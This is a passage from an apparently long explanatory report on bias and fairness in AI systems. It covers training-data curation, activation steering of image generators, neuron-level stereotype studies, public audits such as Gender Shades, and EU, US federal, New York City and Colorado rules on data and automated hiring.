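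In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model was better at general object recognition 25 times. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it classified least well, was higher 10 times and lower 16 times on CelebA. On UrbanCars it was higher 12 times and lower 13 times, with an average loss of 4.2 percentage points. The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy better than model size did, with correlations of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars.

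The study's best-known result is that curated data, which developers select for quality, improved worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points (first two rows of this table).

| Training data | Selection | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Curated | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Unfiltered | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | Curated | 84.2% | 49.7% |
| DataComp-1B | Curated | 81.1% | 62.0% |
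| CommonPool-1B | Unfiltered | 52.7% | 62.0% |

The 25-point gain was on the test with cars, and the same two datasets gave almost identical results on the test with people. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B show the reverse, with a 28-point difference for people and none for cars. Models trained on the curated MetaCLIP2 data did worse on cars than those trained on unfiltered data. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone, but these averages mix models of different designs, which may account for some of the gap.

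Curation can clearly help, but a filter that improves one kind of accuracy may not improve another. The tests also measure whether a model gets a fact right, such as someone's hair colour, so they would not detect a hostile association like the one between Black men's faces and "criminal" in models trained on LAION's data.

### Steering an image generator

Ordinary post-training leaves most learned associations in place, so some researchers have tried to change a model's internal activity directly. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for image generators, tested on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.

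They first looked for the layers that matter most, using activation patching, which Yahia and colleagues applied to language models. Here the two runs started from the same random noise, and their prompts named the same occupation but different groups, such as a male and a female nurse. In FLUX.1-dev, patching layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 changed the picture most.

For each of these layers, the researchers trained a vector *c* that moves the model's activity from one group towards the other. They penalised large vectors, which also tended to change details such as the background or lighting. To make a new picture, the program replaces the layer's activity *h* with

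h′ = h + αc,

and rescales the result to the original length of *h*. The number *α* sets the strength of the push. The program does this only early in the process, when the main content of the picture takes shape.

The researchers scored the balance between groups from 0, when every picture shows the same group, to 1, when all groups appear equally often. For two groups with shares *p₁* and *p₂*, the score is

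F = 1 − |p₁ − 0.5| − |p₂ − 0.5|.

An 80-20 split would score 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. The table shows the results for portraits of people in 100 occupations and an automatic rating of picture quality.

| Model and groups | Balance before | Balance after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, gender | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| FLUX.1-dev, race | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.735 | 0.728 |
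| FLUX.1-dev, both | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.735 | 0.710 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, gender | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.749 | 0.739 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, race | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.749 | 0.736 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, both | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.749 | 0.670 |

For gender in FLUX.1-dev, the change is equivalent to going from a split of about 96-4 to one of 70-30. Quality fell by less than 2% when the method changed only gender or only race, but by 11% when it changed both in Stable Diffusion 3. A larger *α* for both traits made both measures worse, with quality falling to 0.551 and the balance score to 0.34. The method added 0.056 seconds per picture in Stable Diffusion 3, much less than the rival methods that Chen and colleagues timed.

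The choice of layers matters less than the method's explanation suggests. Steering randomly chosen layers in Stable Diffusion 3 raised the gender score to 0.43, achieving about two-thirds of the full method's improvement. The scores also depend on DeepFace, the labelling software, which seems biased towards the label "male".

A larger problem is deciding when to use the method. Its score rewards equal shares, which are only one possible target for pictures of chief executives. An operator can choose other shares or turn the steering off, but the method cannot detect when a request, such as one for German soldiers of 1943, calls for different treatment. The researchers tested complicated scenes but did not report a test of historical accuracy.

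### Looking for stereotypes in single neurons

Removing a stereotype would be easier if a model stored it in one place. D'Souza's *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (April 2026) looked for such a place in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. The smallest units of these models, called neurons, each hold a single number that changes with the text.

D'Souza first searched GPT-2 for neurons that were much more active for a stereotyped sentence than for alternatives. Some had activity ratios above 700,000, but a ratio can be this large simply because the neuron is almost inactive for the alternative. Switching off the top neurons one at a time reduced the probability of stereotyped text by an average of 0.03% or less, and nearly half of these changes made stereotyped text slightly more likely.

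In the second experiment, D'Souza trained a separate program to tell from a model's internal activity which of two sentences was the stereotyped one. It was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. With about 5% of the neurons it examined removed, the program did no better than guessing. But when D'Souza switched off the most important neurons in the models themselves, Llama's preference for stereotyped sentences fell only from 58.2% to 57.7%, and GPT-2's from 56.0% to 55.9%, where 50% means no preference. The models' general language ability hardly changed.

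This is probably because many neurons carry overlapping versions of the same association, so it remains when a few are removed. That may also be why Karvonen and Marks, who corrected a whole direction in the model's activity instead of individual neurons, had more success with hiring decisions. D'Souza's models are tiny by current standards, and a larger one might store some associations differently. Still, the study is a warning that a stereotype a program can detect inside a model may not be removable there.

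### Public tests that changed products

Developers can tell whether a change to the data or the model worked only by testing the finished system. In the best-known example, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people's gender from photographs. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and reported results for each combination of skin tone and gender.

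The software's error rate was as high as 35% for darker-skinned women and never above 1% for lighter-skinned men, a gap that the overall error rates of 6% to 12% did not show. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions of the three products and added two companies that the first study had not named.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
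|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first study had all improved, while Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, had error rates similar to those the three had started with. Publicity therefore probably caused much of the improvement, although the named companies were not chosen at random. The three companies also knew which pictures the researchers had used, so they may have improved more on this test than in ordinary use.

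Fixing the errors left open whether the products should exist. More accurate face-analysis software can also make surveillance more effective. Microsoft later withdrew its gender classifier despite its low error rate.

### Testing by group today

Testing by group is now common but uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their models' scores on BBQ, but *StereoTales* showed that a model with a high score can still write stereotyped stories. In 2024 OpenAI ran a large swap test on ChatGPT, changing the user's name in requests based on real conversations. It found harmful stereotypes in roughly one in 1,000 responses. Such tests are closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice questions, but only a company with access to private conversations can run them. Most developers of speech recognition still don't account for accents in their tests.

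Small groups are hard to test. When Xiang and colleagues divided FHIBE by combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, they got 1,234 groups with a median of nine pictures each. Software that is wrong on 10% of pictures has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of making no mistakes on nine independent pictures. A developer should report how many people are in each group and how uncertain each result is. It should also choose its measure of fairness in advance, because several common measures can conflict.

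### Involving the people affected

Members of a group can supply data that a web crawl misses and notice faults that outsiders overlook. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked the public to record themselves reading Māori phrases. About 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used it to build speech recognition for the language. The broadcaster kept control of the recordings so that outside companies could not use them without permission.

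The public can also help write a model's rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The two were about equally capable, but the first showed less bias on BBQ in all nine categories the researchers tested. The result is encouraging, but the experiment compared only two sets of principles, and Anthropic's staff decided how to turn the votes into training instructions.

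*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane and others, warns that companies can use consultation to make a finished decision look legitimate. Consultation can also become unpaid work for people already harmed by a bad system. These problems are less serious when participants are paid, join before the main decisions and can stop a project. Even then, no panel can represent everyone in a group, and asking people what they want does not show whether the system delivers it, so developers still need to test how the system performs for each group.

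### What written principles leave open

Some developers publish a document describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says it has reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first, within limits that OpenAI sets. The company also removed much of its detailed advice on style, because it thinks more capable models need good judgement in situations that no instruction covers.

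A short list of values has advantages over a long list of rules. A list of rules would probably not have covered the message "I am alone with an Algerian", but a model trained to consider the user's intent would have had a reason to ask what the person wanted. If the list of values is public, critics can also compare a company's products with its promises.

But these values are too general to settle many disputes about fairness. If someone asks for a picture of a chief executive without saying who should appear, faithfulness to intent gives little guidance. Honesty might be a reason to match the workforce, while harm minimisation might be a reason to show more women, so two people who accept all five values could still choose different pictures.

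Detailed rules would make the outcome easier to predict and test, but they could fail in situations the developer did not foresee. One compromise is to publish the general values with worked examples, including the intended mix of people for open-ended requests. The developer also has to check that the model follows this guidance, because models can classify a stereotype as harmful and still produce it.

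### The European Union's data rules

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to choose staff. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

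These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July, and the duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into other products, the trade association Leaseurope gives the date as 2 August 2028.

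According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU delayed these duties because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check them. A company can reasonably object to a duty when nobody can yet explain how to meet it. But the delay means that job applicants and borrowers must wait at least 16 months longer for this protection, although European laws on discrimination and data protection already apply.

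To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a developer usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which European privacy law protects as sensitive data. The amendment adds an Article 4a, which lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would be enough. They must restrict access to it, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

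The original Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to companies that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI, but does not require them to run such checks. The two European data protection authorities had asked for a narrow exception with strong safeguards, according to National Law Review. Their caution is understandable because a list of people's ethnicity or religion could do great harm if misused, but without such data a company may be unable to tell whether it is discriminating.

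Many faults in this field began with unrepresentative data, which supports the case for Article 10. Its weakness is that the phrase "sufficiently representative" does not specify which population the data should represent. Good training data also cannot prevent every kind of bias, as the hiring game with invented groups showed.

### The US order against "woke AI"

American federal policy has focused instead on the fear that developers distort their models in the name of diversity. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites errors like those in Gemini's pictures of historical figures. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to ask suppliers for documents, such as a summary of the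 model's training and limits, and for a way to report bad answers.

The order applies only to what the government buys, but it could also affect other customers, since a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. The case for the order is easy to understand, because government departments need accurate answers to factual questions, and Gemini's pictures showed that an attempt to increase diversity can produce inaccurate images. The order does allow a model to express an ideological judgement if the user asks for it or can readily see that the developer built it in.

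The main objection is that the order treats some contested ideas as ideology but not others. Its list of objectionable content includes "unconscious bias", "systemic racism" and the manipulation of how race or sex appears in a model's output. But a developer that leaves a model trained on web data uncorrected also chooses who appears in its pictures, and those pictures may be less accurate than corrected ones. Adjusting Stable Diffusion to show more female teachers, for example, would make its pictures more accurate. A cautious supplier might still avoid such a correction for fear that an official would call it ideological.

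### Hiring rules in New York City and Colorado

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The law does not require the audit to cover age or disability, and it does not set a result that a tool must achieve.

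Publishing results can put pressure on companies, as it did after *Gender Shades*, but few employers appear to have published any. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of 391 employers, found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may have been complying with the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had found one apparent violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

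Colorado tried a broader approach. Its 2024 law, which never took effect, would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Technology companies complained of the cost, and many people in the industry warned that the law would keep companies out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. A federal order of December 2025 included another objection, that the law might force AI models to give false answers. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the replacement bill, called the original "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

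Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the yearly assessments of a system's impact, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Companies must still disclose their use of automated tools and keep records when the tools influence important decisions, such as those about jobs. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

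The detailed rules, which the attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026, address the loophole that weakened New York's law. If a tool ranks or scores an applicant and the employer looks at the result before deciding, the state presumes that the result influenced the decision (Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). To challenge this, the employer needs evidence that the recruiter considered other information, had enough time and was free to disagree with the tool.

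The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, had asked for a narrower presumption. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) also argued that companies needed at least 12 months to prepare and that the state had not estimated their costs. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, wanted stronger rules.

The presumption is reasonable because the employer, unlike the applicant, knows how its recruiters use a score. But the law relies mainly on disclosure, and applicants who learn that software scored them still cannot tell whether it scores older people lower. New York's audits produce some figures by group, but not by age. Colorado gives applicants better information about when a tool influenced a decision, but no longer requires the yearly assessments that might have revealed a bias.
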